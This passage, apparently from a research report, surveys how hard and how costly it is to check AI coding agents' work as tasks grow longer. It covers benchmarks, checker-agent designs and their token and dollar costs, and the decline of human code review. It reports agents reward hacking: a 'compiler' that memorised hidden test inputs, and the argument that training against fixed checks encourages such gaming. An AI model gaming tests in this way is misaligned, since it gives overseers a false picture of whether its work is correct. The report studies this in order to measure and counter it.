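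The best model, GPT 5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the stages. When Orlanski and colleagues left out the tests repeated from earlier stages, it passed at 28.1%. So at nearly half the stages where the model passed all the new tests, it failed an older one. Some of these failures were probably old mistakes rather than new damage, because a feature that was wrong at the second stage fails its tests again at the third. No model completed a whole problem without an error. Stronger models have appeared since, but the comparison still shows how much can be missed by checking only the latest work.

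The code also became harder to change. In 77% of the runs, a growing share of its complexity ended up in functions that were already complex. In one problem, the agent has to build a tool that searches Python code, then extend it to JavaScript and C++, and later to Go, Rust and Java. If the agent writes the rules for Python directly into the main search function, it has to rework that function for each new language. Selecting tests by dependency wouldn't help with such a design either, because if every feature runs through the same function, every change to it affects every test.

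The cost of writing each stage's code rose 2.2-fold from the first stage to the last, but this figure excludes the cost of checking it. Success rates on another benchmark, *EvoClaw*, also suggest that agents struggle more as a project grows. According to *Agentic Software* (2026), agents scored over 80% on isolated programming tasks but at most 38% when they had to keep developing the same software. Some of this gap could be due to differences in task difficulty. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) avoids this problem by setting the same tasks twice, once on top of the agent's accumulated code and once on a clean copy of the official version.

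In *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote 30 programs, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. They could see tests that covered each feature separately, but not the hidden tests that combined those features. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the worst gaps between visible and hidden results were much larger for long programs than for short ones. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Zhao and colleagues treat the gap as a measure of *reward hacking*, in which a system satisfies the test instead of the purpose behind it. Some agents did cheat, including one whose "compiler" had memorised the test inputs, but ordinary integration errors would also produce a gap.

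The number of visible tests hardly changed with program size. The short tasks averaged 53 tests for about 5,000 lines of code, and the long ones averaged 54 for about 46,000. The results therefore show that checking misses more faults when a program grows ninefold and the amount of checking stays the same. They do not show how much extra checking would have prevented the increase.

### What a checker adds to an agent's costs

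Cost figures are available for two 2026 systems in which an AI checks long tasks. In *LongHorizon-Harness*, by Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), a manager agent sets one subtask at a time, a second agent carries it out, and a third inspects the result but cannot change it. Only findings confirmed by the third agent go into the record that later subtasks rely on. The table compares this arrangement with a single agent using the same model, Qwen 3.7-Plus. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

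| Benchmark | Tasks completed, single agent | Tasks completed, with checker | Total tokens, relative to single agent | Checker's share of tokens | Checker's tokens, relative to single agent's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench | 51.8% | 80.7% | 2.3 times | 19.4% | 45% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 2.8% | 8.3% | 3.6 times | 24.8% | 89% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 69.7% | 77.2% | 0.76 times | 38.1% | 29% |

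(The OSWorld figures count only the tokens that the models wrote, and the single agent there worked under different settings.)

On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the whole arrangement used fewer tokens than one unchecked agent. The effect on token use also depends on the model. On 17 tasks involving games, adding the manager and the checker tripled Qwen's token use but cut Claude Opus 4.7's by a third. Ma and colleagues suggest that a stronger model needs fewer rounds of correction.

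The checker mainly checks the latest subtask and whether protected files have changed, so it does not repeat every earlier check. This limits the work in each round, but damage to earlier work could go unnoticed if the subtask's instructions don't mention it. Some checks also can't be repeated. One task asked for screenshots of the errors in a spreadsheet before and after a repair. The single agent repaired the spreadsheet before it took all the "before" screenshots, and scored 0.45 out of 1. When the manager kept track of what was missing, the agents took the screenshots first and scored 0.87.

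In *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a model checked ten attempts at the same office or programming task without a reference answer. It looked in the source files for evidence to decide between attempts that disagreed, and when the attempts agreed, it looked for evidence that they were all wrong. This second search was necessary because, on a benchmark of banking, legal and consulting tasks, 34% of the values that all ten attempts agreed on were incorrect.

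Choosing the best attempt in this way cost $1.44 per task with Gemini 3.5 Flash and $3.92 with Claude Opus 4.8. Choosing and correcting an attempt cost about three times as much. Producing ten attempts cost more still, at about $40, based on a total of over $100,000 for roughly 26,000 attempts. Checking left many errors in place. With corrections, the average score across five benchmarks rose by just over 6 points with each model, to 53 for Gemini and 56 for Claude.

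*The Verification Horizon* (June 2026) gives a reason to expect such checkers to need regular replacement. It argues that coding agents can now produce complex work more easily than anyone can reliably check it, and that no fixed check stays effective as models improve. Training a model against a check encourages reward hacking. If the argument is right, people have to keep revising the tests as well as the code, and may have to run each new test on work that passed the old ones. The argument is mainly about training rewards, so it does not settle how much extra work this would mean in an ordinary project.

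No study has directly measured how the cost of checking an agent's work grows with the length of the task. Ma et al. and Zhang et al. report costs per task but do not break them down by length. A direct measurement would use one kind of task at several lengths and record how much checking each length needs to keep the share of missed errors the same.

### When people have to keep up

The most detailed record of checking by people comes from the company that He and colleagues studied. Developers there proposed 21 changes each per month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. The typical change grew from 35 lines to 61, and the number of changes across the company rose 3.1-fold. Together, these last two increases suggest that there were about five times as many lines to review, with 1.5 times as many reviewers.

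Reviewers coped mainly by approving more changes without comment. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while the number of silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of changes that got automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and in the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. Quality therefore did not suddenly collapse, but this doesn't show that the missing human review was unnecessary, because automated reviewers may have caught the faults that human reviewers would have found. Although the share of reversed changes held steady, the number of reversals per developer rose about 1.4-fold.

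Adopting AI raised a developer's output by about 44% in codebases started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, which is statistically indistinguishable from no gain. The difference may arise because changes to an older system have to fit with more existing parts. But the newer code also used more modern technology, and He and colleagues could not separate the two explanations.

Human review has become thinner elsewhere too. Bodkin and colleagues examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level on changes made with AI, and to 46% on changes with no detectable AI use. People still reviewed about 80% of the changes with no detectable AI use, so counting reviewed changes alone would have missed most of the decline.
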